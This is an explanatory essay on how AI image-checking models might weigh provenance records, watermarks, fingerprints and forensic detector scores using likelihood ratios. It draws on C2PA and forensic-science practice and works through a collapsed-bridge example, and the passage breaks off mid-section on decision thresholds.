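# Should AI models weigh images and video by their provenance and forensic reliability?

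## Provenance records, watermarks and forensic tests

A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, is sometimes used to check pictures. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a collapsed road bridge with no caption or source and asks whether it is real. The model can look for bent railings that lead nowhere or lettering that doesn't form words. It may also have other evidence: a signed history of the file, a reading of a hidden watermark in the pixels, or a score from software that searches for traces of AI generation. Each of these can be missing, wrong or forged. How much weight should the model give each one, and what should it conclude when one is missing?

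"Is it real?" can be a question about a file's origin or about the event it shows. An origin claim might be that the file came from a camera and nobody altered it afterwards. An event claim might be that this bridge fell in this town this morning. Either claim can be true when the other is false. An unaltered camera photograph of a bridge that fell ten years ago in another country supports a false event claim if somebody posts it as today's news. A resident may also have run a blurred phone picture of today's collapse through an AI sharpening tool, in which case the event claim is true even though the picture is no longer an unaltered photograph.

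Most of the technology in this field deals with where files come from. The central term, provenance, means a file's origin and what people and software have done to it since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. In its public explainer, C2PA says that provenance can help establish where content came from but cannot by itself show whether the content is true.

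### Unsigned metadata and signed records

The oldest of the signals is the descriptive data that cameras and editing programs write into an image file. Exif fields typically hold the capture time, the camera model and sometimes the coordinates; IPTC fields hold captions and credits. No signature protects these fields. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, notes that anyone can edit them easily. Unsigned metadata is therefore at best a lead, which can be checked by comparing the capture time with the shadows in the image, or the coordinates with a map. It also matters who would gain from a false value. Someone passing off a 2016 bridge collapse as new has a reason to change the date to today and none to leave it alone, so an old date deserves more weight than a current one.

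From January 2027, California will require large online platforms to look for provenance data that follow widely adopted specifications and to disclose some of the data to users. Young and colleagues warn that such requirements could expose a broad public to manipulated Exif and IPTC fields, which are unsigned.

C2PA's answer is to sign the statements. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes the three parts of a signed record, which the standard calls a manifest and companies market as Content Credentials. Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as which device captured it or what edit someone made. A claim lists the assertions and ties them together. The signer seals the claim with a claim signature, made using a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key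 can then confirm that the private key signed exactly this claim.

The statements can describe AI use in detail. If a model generated an image from scratch, the record starts with a "created" action and a source type that means output of a trained model. If someone altered an existing photograph with AI, the record starts with an "opened" action that points to the earlier file, followed by the edit and its own AI label. Human edits have a separate source type. A record can also mark the regions that AI changed, so someone checking the bridge photograph could learn that the signer declared an AI edit to the sky and none to the roadway.

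In the current scheme, a provenance record is signed by a tool, such as a camera, an editing program or an AI image service. A publisher that wants to put its name to a picture adds an identity statement, signed with a second certificate, according to an FAQ from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news organisations (IPTC, 2026). IPTC also recommends that news publishers remove all existing C2PA data at publication and attach a new record containing only what they are willing to attest, because the old one might expose a photographer's location. This is sensible, but anyone checking the picture may then find a record that identifies a reputable newspaper and contains nothing about a camera.

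The signer also does not vouch for everything in its own record. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, distinguishes "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own, from "gathered" ones, which reached the signing tool from elsewhere. Information that a person typed in counts as gathered. If a photographer types the name of a bridge into an editing program, the program's maker has not confirmed that the name is correct.

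### How software validates a signed record

If the bridge photograph carries a provenance record, software called a validator has to run a series of checks before anyone can use the record's contents. The specification allows any order, but the checks are easiest to follow in the order below.

The validator first looks for the record inside the file, which may hold a stack of records, one for each tool that handled the picture and kept its history. The last in the stack is the active one, and only its tie to the file can be tested directly. The files used in earlier stages are usually not included, so for those stages the validator relies on the results that earlier tools recorded. If the image has no embedded record, the validator can follow a web address in the file's metadata or in the server's response, or look for a companion file of the same name.

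The validator next checks the claim's signature using the public key from the signer's certificate, a small file in which an authority links a key to a named holder. It also recomputes a hash for each assertion and compares it with the value in the claim. A hash is a short code calculated from data, built so that any change to the data produces a different code. Nobody can therefore change "output of a trained model" to "captured by a camera" without breaking either the hash match or the original signature.

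A valid signature is of little use if the signer is unknown, since anyone can generate a key and write a certificate for it under any name. The validator therefore checks the signer against a trust list, the set of certificate authorities whose certificates it accepts. It follows the chain of issuing authorities up from the signer's certificate until it reaches one on the list or the chain ends. C2PA (2025) describes how authorities join the coalition's list by meeting a published certificate policy. Validators may add other lists, and users may add signers they know personally, so two tools that both follow the specification can give different results on whether the same record is trusted.

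Certificates also expire, and authorities sometimes withdraw them. An independent time-stamping service can show that a signature existed by a certain time, which keeps the record valid after the certificate expires. Withdrawal is harder to check, because asking the authority online can reveal to an observer which file someone is examining. The specification makes that query optional, and a validator that skips it reports a notice rather than a failure.

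Last, the validator checks the file itself. The record contains a hash $h = H(B)$, where $B$ is the bytes of the file at signing, minus the space for the record and any other excluded parts. The validator computes $H(B')$ from the corresponding bytes $B'$ of the file in hand. If the two hashes match, the covered bytes have not changed. The check fails if those bytes have changed even slightly.

Signing tools may leave ordinary metadata such as Exif out of the hash. Someone could then change the Exif date on the bridge photograph after signing, and the file would still pass validation. Under C2PA's rules, the excluded fields are not the signer's statements, so the signer vouches for the date only if the tool copies it into the signed part.

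The possible results support quite different conclusions:

| Result of the check | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No record found | Nothing about this file's history; a search by watermark or fingerprint is still possible |
| Signature fails | Nobody can attribute the statements to the named signer |
| Signer leads to no listed authority | The record may be intact, but the validator has no accepted basis for the signer's identity |
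| Certificate expired and no trusted time-stamp | The record fails, although the picture may be exactly as the signer left it |
| File hash differs | Either the file changed after signing or the validator found the wrong record |
| All checks pass | A listed authority certified the signer, and the covered parts of the file are unchanged since signing |

The specification advises programs not to display the contents of a record that fails validation. Programs that display them anyway must warn that the contents cannot be attributed to the signer. The same rule would suit developers who pass records to a model, because a vivid statement in the prompt could influence the model even if it came from a record that failed validation.

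### What a valid signature leaves open

Even the last row of that table supports only a modest conclusion, because a signature ties a statement to a signer but doesn't make the statement true. Google Cloud, whose image and video models sign their output automatically, tells developers that C2PA does not sort media into real and fake, and that an AI-generated image counts as "authentic" if valid credentials describe how it was made. If the bridge photograph is such an image, its valid record is strong evidence that it does not show a real collapse. If a model were told only that the credentials were valid and inferred that the picture was real, it would be wrong.

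Even when a record points to a camera, its origin claim is safe only if the device kept its key secret, its software signed only what the sensor captured, and the maintainer of the trust list removed any signers found to be compromised. Young and colleagues doubt the first two conditions for a conventional offline camera, and conclude that it cannot deliver high-confidence results without a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware where signing takes place. C2PA's certificates now include a security level, which lets a validator tell a well-protected signer from a weak one. Researchers have obtained valid signatures on false records, as the section on attacks describes.

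A valid signature does not prove that the event shown took place. A camera aimed at a printed picture of a collapsed bridge can truthfully sign that it took a photograph. A signed capture time and location would help much more, because they tie the file to a time and place, but the name of the bridge and the cause of its collapse still come from whoever describes the image. Young and colleagues rightly say that the rest depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

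### Watermarks, fingerprints and lost records

C2PA calls the exact hash a hard binding. It detects any change to a file's bytes, which makes it useful but also fragile, because everyday handling changes those bytes. If a social media platform shrinks the bridge photograph to fit a phone screen, the hash no longer matches, even though people see the same picture. Usually there is no hash left to check, because many platforms discard the record that contains it.

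A soft binding is based on the picture's content instead of its bytes. Its only purpose in the C2PA standard is to find a copy of the provenance record in a database after the file has lost its own. The standard recognises two kinds, invisible watermarks and fingerprints, both of which also have uses outside it.

An invisible watermark is a slight, deliberate change to an image's pixels. An encoder adds the pattern and a matching decoder later looks for it. The pattern may carry an identifier or simply mark the picture as AI-generated. Google adds one such watermark, SynthID, to images from its Gemini models alongside a signed record, and IPTC reports that OpenAI has announced it will adopt SynthID too. Anyone with access to an encoder can add its watermark. Some companies keep their encoders secret, others license them to selected partners, and Adobe has published its TrustMark system openly.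 Because TrustMark is open, according to IPTC, it protects against accidental loss of a record but not against deliberate removal. At best, detecting a watermark shows that the picture, or one it derives from, passed through a particular encoder. Detection is statistical, so decoders miss some watermarks and sometimes report ones that aren't there.

To fingerprint an image, software reduces it to a coarse version and computes a short code from that, leaving the original unchanged. It then searches a database for similar codes, usually by counting the positions where two codes differ and treating the pair as a match if the count is below a cut-off. A higher cut-off catches more heavily cropped copies but also produces more false matches, such as two different photographs of the same bridge. Anyone with the algorithm can compute a fingerprint, but whoever runs the database decides what it contains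 and how reliable its dates are.

A match establishes only that a very similar picture was already in the database, but this can be useful for checking claims about events. If the bridge photograph matches one that a news agency stored in 2016, it does not show a collapse from this morning, whatever its signature or pixels look like. A failed search is much weaker evidence, since most new photographs are not in any database.

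A record recovered through a soft binding describes the file that the signer had. The shrunken copy on the phone will fail the hard binding by design, so nothing cryptographic connects it to the recovered statements. The watermark may also have survived a significant edit. If someone painted a bus into the river, the decoder might still find the identifier and return the record of the picture without the bus. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any record that a fingerprint search returns, and IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original for comparison. This comparison is one of the few steps here that require looking at the pictures, and a vision-language model could plausibly do it.

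The methods have complementary strengths. Young and colleagues judge that signed records resist forgery and watermarks resist removal by platforms, but that neither resists a determined attempt at removal. They prefer to combine the two, with a watermark holding an identifier that leads to a record signed by a well-protected system. They would reserve fingerprints for manual investigation, because false matches and storage costs make them a poor basis for automatic verdicts.

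### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector works from the picture alone, whereas the signals described so far depend on a record or mark that someone left in the file or in a database. The detector is software, usually a neural network trained on large sets of camera images and generated or altered ones, that looks for statistical differences between them. These may lie in sensor noise, in traces of repeated compression, or in regularities that image generators produce and nobody would notice by eye. The output is a score, often between 0 and 1, and some detectors also map the areas that look altered.

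A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the picture is fake only if somebody has calibrated the detector, that is, checked that about nine in ten pictures with this score are fake. Even then, it has that meaning only for a mix of pictures like the one in the test. A new generator, a screenshot or compression can make a picture unlike anything in the detector's training data. A checker needs to know how many times more often such a score occurs for fake pictures than for real ones. This is the likelihood ratio, which the next section discusses.

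Anyone can run many of these detectors, so a person making a fake can keep adjusting it until the score drops. At best, a detector provides evidence about the origin claim, with an error rate measured on similar material. It cannot distinguish a photograph of a bridge that collapsed today from one of a bridge that collapsed in 2016, since both are real photographs.

Detectors, which look for signs of AI generation, are easy to confuse with validators, which read C2PA data, because a product may present either as a check for AI. IPTC states that C2PA validators do not check whether content is AI-generated. They extract the information the creator or publisher attached and test whether anything has changed. An AI-generated image with no C2PA record therefore triggers no warning.

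### How a signal reaches a model

A signal can influence a model only if it reaches the model as pixels, text in the prompt, or tool output.

Software usually decodes an image file into a grid of colour values, often resizes it, and converts the grid into numbers that the model processes. Decoding discards the signed record, which is stored in another part of the file. The model then has no signature to verify and no original bytes to hash, however well it can interpret the scene. Some applications instead place the upload in a workspace where the model can run programs. There, the model could run a validator and read the result, but the validator would do the checking. Even if a company signs the images its models produce, those models may not receive the records in images that users upload.

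An invisible watermark is carried in the pixels themselves, though resizing can damage it. Reading it requires the right decoder, which for a proprietary system belongs to the company, so a model that reports a SynthID watermark just from looking at a picture is guessing.

A model can easily read visible marks, but they prove almost nothing. LinkedIn overlays a small "cr" pin on images with valid Content Credentials but, as IPTC notes, strips the record from the version it displays. A screenshot of the bridge photograph from LinkedIn would include the pin but no record. Anyone can also draw the same pin on any picture.

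Provenance information can also reach a model as text. The user may write that a photograph has valid credentials or paste in its Exif data, or an application may extract the metadata and add it to the prompt. The reliability of this text depends entirely on who produced it. A user's claim that a check succeeded is unverified unless the application ran the check itself.

In the third route, software checks the file and returns a result. One example is *Reader*, part of a set of open-source tools from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that Adobe founded. According to its documentation, *Reader* reads the provenance records in a file and returns them as structured data, along with an overall validation state and the results behind it. A watermark decoder or forensic detector can serve a model in the same way, returning an identifier or a score instead of a validation state.

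The result is useful only under two conditions. First, the tool must receive the original upload. A copy that the application has already compressed will have lost its record or will fail the hash comparison, and the model would then blame the photographer for a change the application made. Second, the model must be able to tell the tool's findings from the signer's statements, which arrive in the same block of data. For example, the tool computes that the signature is valid, but the signer asserts that the image was captured at 07:40 this morning, and a stranger may have typed the name of the bridge.

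## How far a signal should move a judgment, in theory

Suppose a tool has examined the photograph of the collapsed bridge and returned a result. How far should that result change a model's opinion? Forensic scientists already have a method for answering this question for DNA, fingerprints and spent cartridges. The method works for pictures with little change, but finding the numbers to put into it is harder.

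### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of evidence arrives:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\neg C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

$C$ is the claim, $\neg C$ is its denial and $E$ is the evidence. The left side is the posterior odds. The right side has the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone has looked at $E$, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable $E$ is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

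The two factors on the right usually come from different sources. The prior depends on details of the case, such as who posted the bridge photograph and whether anyone else has reported a collapse. The likelihood ratio depends on how the signal behaves for true and false claims, which someone can measure in advance. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of how well examiners match spent cartridges to guns, notes that how common true matches are affects the share of reported matches that are correct, but not the ratio. It also notes that every possible answer, including "inconclusive", has a ratio. If a detector returns "inconclusive" for 10 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine photographs, that answer has a ratio of 2 in favour of a fake.

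*Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* recounts an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. It assumes that the value of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. With a few further mild assumptions, that value must be the ratio of the two probabilities or a function of the ratio, such as its logarithm. Anyone who accepts the assumptions can still dispute the two probabilities, but not how to combine them.

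### A good detector and a rare fake

If a detector flags 99 per cent of fakes and 1 per cent of genuine photographs, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01, or 99, in favour of "fake". In a set of 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, it flags 99 of the fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine photographs, so a flagged picture is fake only half the time. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by 99 are even odds.

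*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of detection, watermarking and provenance methods, gives the example of a slightly worse detector, which catches 90 per cent of fakes and has the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate. If 1 picture in 100 is fake, only about 48 per cent of the pictures it flags are fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine pictures that are flagged. Confusing it with the share of flagged pictures that are genuine, which is about 52 per cent here, leads people to conclude wrongly that a flagged picture is 99 per cent likely to be fake.

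The mistake does no harm when the prior is even, because the first detector's flag then does imply a 99 per cent probability that the file is fake. People seldom ask a model about pictures they have no reason to doubt, so the pictures it receives for checking probably include a higher share of fakes than the pictures on a platform as a whole. The same flag on the same file can therefore justify near-certainty in a suspicious case and little concern in a scan of every upload. Searches make the problem worse. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in a search through 100,000 guns, each equally likely to be the source. The odds that any particular matching gun is the source are still only 1 to 10.

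A ratio of 99 for the verdict "flagged" is also an average over all the scores that lead to that verdict. Suppose the detector flags every score above 0.5, and that 1 per cent of fakes and 0.5 per cent of genuine photographs score between 0.50 and 0.55. A picture in that band is flagged, but the ratio for its score is only 2. If the tool returns the score, the model should use the ratio for that score.

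### What sets the weight of a signed record

The same arithmetic applies to signed records, though the rates here are invented. Suppose 1 per cent of genuine photographs carry a valid record from a camera, and so do 1 in 100,000 fakes. The record then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of a genuine photograph, and a model that started at 50 per cent confidence that the photograph was genuine should end at 99.9 per cent. Now suppose forgery gets easier without any change to the signature algorithm, perhaps because someone sells a leaked signing key, and 1 fake in 1,000 carries a valid record. The ratio falls to 10, and the model should end at 91 per cent.

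| Genuine photographs with a valid camera record | Fakes with one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "genuine", starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 50% | 1% |

What matters is how common forgery is relative to honest use. If ten times as many photographers sign their pictures, the record regains much of the weight that the leaked key cost it, as the third row shows. (A missing record has its own ratio, which in the first row is 0.99 and so means almost nothing; the next section looks at absence with real counts.)

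The strength of the cipher has little effect on how far a valid record should move a judgment. The rate at which fakes carry valid records includes every way that can happen: a stolen key, a camera that signs a picture of a screen, an authority that certifies the wrong party, or a broken cipher. A broken cipher is already so improbable that making the cipher a million times harder to break would barely change the total. DNA laboratories face the same problem. If one person in a billion shares a profile but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every thousand comparisons of different people, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, not a billion.

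The rate also has to come from fakes made for a similar purpose to the suspected one. Most people who generate a picture have no use for a false camera record, but someone fabricating evidence for an insurance claim does, and might pay for one. A ratio learned from ordinary social media pictures would therefore be too high in the disputes where a record matters most.

Researchers tend to leave this rate out. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) defines five classes of attacker. The strongest obtains a C2PA signing key for less than $50,000. The paper excludes that attacker from its measurements on the grounds that no purely cryptographic defence exists once an attacker has the key. This is a fair reason for not scoring the defence, but it means that the benchmark, even with 72,000 samples, cannot supply the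 denominator for a signed record.

### From the file to the event

A large ratio for an origin claim can shrink to almost nothing for an event claim. Suppose the claim is now that the bridge fell this morning, and that the camera record contains no time or place. When such a claim is true, 1 per cent of the photographs carry a valid record, as before. When it is false, suppose that 80 per cent of the pictures are old photographs of other collapses and 20 per cent are fakes. The old photographs are real, so 1 per cent of them carry valid records too. Among false claims the record therefore turns up at a rate of

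$$0.8\times 0.01+0.2\times 0.00001\approx 0.008$$

and the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.008, or 1.25. The record that was worth 1,000 on the question of origin is worth next to nothing here. A signed capture time and location could restore most of the difference.

*Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* separates propositions about the source of a trace from propositions about who committed the crime. Moving from the first to the second requires additional quantities, such as the probability that the trace is relevant to the crime and the probability that the person left it innocently. Similarly, moving from whether a photograph is real to whether the story it illustrates is true requires an estimate of how often people illustrate false stories with real photographs.

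Jia and colleagues build their whole framework around this separation. They describe checking as a chain:

$$x \longrightarrow S(x,\sigma)\longrightarrow E_v(q\mid x,\sigma)\longrightarrow a$$

The file $x$ yields a set of signals $S$, from which a checker $v$ forms an assessment $E_v$ of one bounded claim $q$ and then chooses an action $a$. The checker's situation, $\sigma$, includes what they can access, which issuers they trust, what route the file has taken, and how common they expect the claim to be. Each step from file to action needs to be justified. For the bridge photograph, "a camera took this", "nobody has altered the roadway" and "the bridge fell today" would be three separate claims, each with its own assessment. An AI edit to the sky is relevant to a claim about the sky but provides little evidence about the roadway, so Jia and colleagues would also keep each signal attached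 to the region or stretch of video it describes.

They also define durability, the probability that a checker can still recover a signal after the processing a file is likely to meet, given that it was recoverable beforehand. Durability matters for weighting because the likelihood ratio has to use the detection rate after that processing. A decoder might find a watermark in 98 per cent of freshly marked pictures and report one in 0.1 per cent of unmarked ones, so a positive reading has a ratio of 980 in favour of "marked". If only half the marks survive a social media platform, the ratio drops to 490, which is still strong. A negative reading weakens much more, from fairly informative to nearly worthless.

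A signal can survive and still mislead, because someone can copy a watermark onto another image, where it remains easy to read but supports a false conclusion. Jia and colleagues therefore ask whether a recovered signal still supports the same claim about the same part of the file.

The framework does not specify how much weight anything deserves. The checker must supply $E_v$, and Jia and colleagues present no scoring model for it. The checker can use likelihood ratios, provided each is stated with the claim it applies to and the conditions that produced it.

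### Counting the same evidence twice

With several signals about one claim, it is tempting to multiply their likelihood ratios. That is correct only if the signals are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. In general, the second ratio has to take account of the first signal:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid C)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid\neg C)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid C)}{P(E_1\mid\neg C)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,C)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg C)}$$

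Suppose two forensic detectors each flag 90 per cent of fakes and 1 per cent of genuine photographs, so that a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 90. If their errors were independent, two flags would have a combined ratio of 8,100. But suppose both developers used the same training pictures, and both detectors react badly to the heavy noise reduction in a certain phone. If the second detector flags 60 per cent of the genuine photographs that the first flags, and 95 per cent of the fakes that the first flags, then both flag 0.6 per cent of all genuine photographs and 85.5 per cent of all fakes. Their combined ratio is about 142.

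If 1 picture in 1,000 is fake, a model that treats the two detectors as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios will conclude that a flagged picture is 89 per cent likely to be fake. The correct figure is about 12 per cent, only slightly more than the 8 per cent that one detector alone would give. The model would therefore call the picture fake when it is probably real.

Jia and colleagues recommend grouping signals that share training data, an issuer or a vulnerability, and assessing each group jointly. Two records from the same certificate authority may belong in one group because a single compromise could produce both. Signals of different types can also share a weakness. For example, redrawing a picture with an image generator may remove both the watermark and the traces a detector relies on.

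Pictures can also depend on each other, so three views of the collapsed bridge from different angles may not be three independent pieces of evidence. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that image generators now accept reference pictures and keep people and objects consistent across outputs. Google's Nano Banana Pro, for instance, takes up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent. One person can therefore produce a whole set of matching scenes, so agreement among them is weak corroboration. A checker needs to know whether the pictures came from people who did not share material, and comparing details such as the bridge's railings cannot establish that.

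Usually nobody has measured how far two signals overlap. British DNA practice offers a crude remedy, which is to cap the combined ratio. According to *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, analysts multiply probabilities across many places in the genome, which produces enormous ratios. When the Forensic Science Service introduced a ten-marker test, it reported no ratio above one billion, because researchers had not tested the independence assumption enough to justify a higher figure. The cap was meant to be temporary, and researchers have still not found large dependence effects. Image checkers have less reason to assume independence, since detectors often share training data. A developer could reasonably cap the combined ratio of any untested group of signals at the ratio of the strongest one, or slightly above.

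### A formula that can only add support

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose an explicit way to combine signals for military commanders, courts and regulators. They use a signed record, a watermark and a zero-knowledge attestation, which is a cryptographic proof that an approved model produced the file and which reveals neither the model's weights nor the prompt. Each signal $i$ gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_i$ that depends on the legal setting. The overall score is

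$$\mathcal{L}=1-\prod_i\left(1-w_i s_i\right)$$

This way of combining signals comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that allows part of the belief assigned to a source to stay uncommitted. Each signal removes a fraction of the remaining doubt. For domestic courts, the published weights are 0.60 for the signed record, 0.30 for the watermark and 0.10 for the attestation. The procedure then computes $\Lambda=\mathcal{L}/(1-\mathcal{L})$, treats $\Lambda$ as a likelihood ratio, and accepts the file if $\Lambda$ is at least 10.

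It takes only a few lines to see what these numbers imply:

| Signals present, each with a perfect score | $\mathcal{L}$ | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Watermark only | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Signed record only | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Signed record and watermark | 0.72 | 2.6 |
| All three | 0.75 | 3.0 |

No file can pass the procedure, because even a picture with a flawless record, watermark and attestation reaches only 3 and fails. A perfect watermark reading on its own gets a ratio below 1, which in Bayes' rule would count against the claim it supports. A file with no signals gets a ratio of 0, which would make the claim impossible no matter how good the other evidence is. The paper still lists the court standard as met for ordinary processing and for regeneration by another model, which its published weights and procedure cannot produce.

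The expression $\mathcal{L}/(1-\mathcal{L})$ turns a probability into odds. Those odds would be a likelihood ratio only if $\mathcal{L}$ were a calibrated probability for someone who began at even odds, and nothing in the method ensures that it is. The method searches for weights that add up to one and minimize the penalty for errors. Because the weights must add up to one, the score cannot reach the cut-off of 10 unless a single signal holds about nine-tenths of the weight.

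The paper's own measurements suggest a very different figure. After ordinary processing, the combined system detected 92.1 per cent of generated items at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, so a detection in those conditions has a likelihood ratio of about 921 in favour of generated media. The paper does this calculation correctly elsewhere, deriving a ratio of about 99 from a 99 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false positive rate.

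Even with better weights, another signal could raise the score or leave it unchanged but never lower it, because every factor in the product lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the bridge photograph has a valid camera record, and a decoder then finds a watermark that an image generator adds to its output. The watermark is evidence against the claim that a camera took the picture, yet including it in the formula raises the score from 0.60 to 0.72. This conflict does not arise in the benchmark, which consists of AI-generated items whose records and watermarks support the same conclusion. The full Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign support to the opposite claim, but this version leaves that out. With likelihood ratios, a contradictory signal has a ratio below 1 and lowers the odds, though a later section discusses what to do when two strong signals disagree.

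The formula could still help sort a review queue, with the best-documented files at one end, but it should not be used to give a model a probability.

### How forensic scientists turn a score into a ratio

Forensic laboratories have spent years working out how to obtain the likelihood ratio that the formula takes as given. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) explains the process for face comparison. A recognition system returns a similarity score, which has no forensic meaning by itself. To convert it into a likelihood ratio, the laboratory must first collect scores from pairs of pictures known to show the same person and from pairs known to show different people, then model how often each score arises in each group. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the international standard ISO 21043 recommend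 reporting evidence as a likelihood ratio, and *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* names the Royal Statistical Society as another supporter.

Camera identification is the closest worked example to the problem here. Tiny flaws in a sensor make some pixels respond a little more strongly to light than others, which leaves a faint, fixed noise pattern in every picture the camera takes. An examiner estimates the pattern from a set of plain, evenly lit pictures and compares it with the noise in the questioned picture. The comparison gives a score from about 0 to a million, and nobody could tell from the score alone how strongly it supports a match.

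Ferrara, Haraksim and Beslay (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods*, converted such scores into likelihood ratios for 34 devices. For still images, they used 7,393 comparisons of a picture with the camera that took it and 243,969 with a different camera. They computed the ratio for each score from a statistical model fitted to all the others. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the ratio supported the wrong conclusion in about 7 per cent of same-camera comparisons and 0.2 per cent of different-camera ones. At 256 by 256 pixels, these figures rose to about 14 and 5 per cent.

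A laboratory that calibrates on one kind of video and applies the result to another can report wrong conclusions with confidence. Many phones, for example, stabilise video by shifting and warping its frames, which knocks the noise pattern out of alignment. When Ferrara and colleagues took the reference pattern from video, at most 1.3 per cent of same-camera comparisons gave misleading results for footage without stabilisation, compared with 34 to 38 per cent for stabilised footage, depending on the method.

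A likelihood ratio that works on average can still fail at some prior odds. For the largest still images, Ferrara and colleagues found that once the prior odds exceeded about 63 to 1, the computed ratios gave worse results than a neutral reference system, which they liken to tossing a coin. An investigator who was already nearly sure would have done better to ignore the analysis. Developers who convert detector scores into likelihood ratios for a model should check them at different prior odds, because an average over all cases would hide this fault.

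The likelihood ratio also depends on the comparison group. *Source‐anchored, trace‐anchored, and general match score‐based likelihood ratios for camera device identification* calculates three versions of it. An examiner can find out how high wrong matches score by comparing the suspect camera with other cameras' pictures, by comparing the questioned picture with other cameras, or by comparing other cameras with pictures they didn't take. These methods measure slightly different things and can give different ratios. An AI detector's false alarm rate similarly depends on which photographs it is measured on. The rate may be 1 per cent on photographs in general but 10 per cent on night photographs from one brand of phone, and a person asking about such a night photograph needs the second number.

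Sensor-noise analysis was once about as well established as any method in image forensics. Geradts and colleagues no longer regard it as a universal gold standard, because processing inside modern phones can leave similar patterns in different devices of the same model. AI detectors face faster change and have less of a track record.

### The case against putting numbers on it

A sceptic can accept the algebra and still object that we lack the numbers to put into it. Nobody can say with confidence what share of fakes carry forged camera records. That share depends on what forgers choose to do, so last year's figure may mislead after one leaked key. A model that gives the bridge photograph a 93.7 per cent chance of being genuine is stating a guess more precisely than the evidence allows.

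In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accept that Bayes' rule applies when a person combines their own prior with their own likelihood ratio, but deny that it applies when a juror combines their own prior with an expert's ratio. The expert's ratio depends on choices about which alternative explanations to consider, how probable each one is and which statistical model to fit, and the juror might have chosen differently.

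In the bridge example, for instance, the ratio of 1.25 rested on a guess that 80 per cent of false stories use old photographs. If only 20 per cent did and the rest used fakes, the ratio would be about 5. When a detection company supplies a model with a ready-made ratio, the company is in the position of the expert, and the model or its user is in the position of the juror.

In a critical commentary replying to the objection, Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) disputed the claim that theory gives no support to passing a ratio from an expert to a decision-maker. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, attributed the objection to a misunderstanding of the method, but they also stated that all parties agree a decision-maker should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration. For a model reading tool output, this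 agreement matters more than the dispute. A ratio should come with the population, processing and date it applies to, so that the model can tell whether it fits the image being assessed.

*Digital evidence exceptionalism?* disputes one writer's claim that the uncertainty in digital evidence is unquantifiable. It argues that a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, so anyone who is unsure can put a number on their uncertainty. This is true but doesn't help much, because one person's ability to state a number gives nobody else a reason to rely on it.

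A model still uses a weight when none is stated. If it becomes more confident after "valid credentials" appears in its prompt, it has given the record some weight. Nobody can check whether that unstated ratio was closer to 10 or 1,000, whereas an explicit ratio can be tested and found wrong.

Lund and Iyer suggest replacing the single figure with ranges. The analyst sets a criterion for which models are reasonable, finds the lowest and highest likelihood ratios those models allow, then repeats this with stricter or looser criteria. The range narrows as the analyst assumes more, and Lund and Iyer call the result an uncertainty pyramid. For the signed record, with 1 per cent adoption and a forgery rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio lies between 10 and 1,000. A picture that started at 50 per cent ends up between 91 and 99.9 per cent, so uncertainty about the forgery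 rate hardly matters for most purposes. A picture that started at 1 per cent ends up anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent, and an AI model should report that the record does not settle the question.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether a range is too wide depends on what somebody will do with the answer. Let $c_F$ be the cost of acting when the claim is false and $c_M$ the cost of failing to act when it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when the posterior odds exceed

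$$\frac{c_F}{c_M}$$

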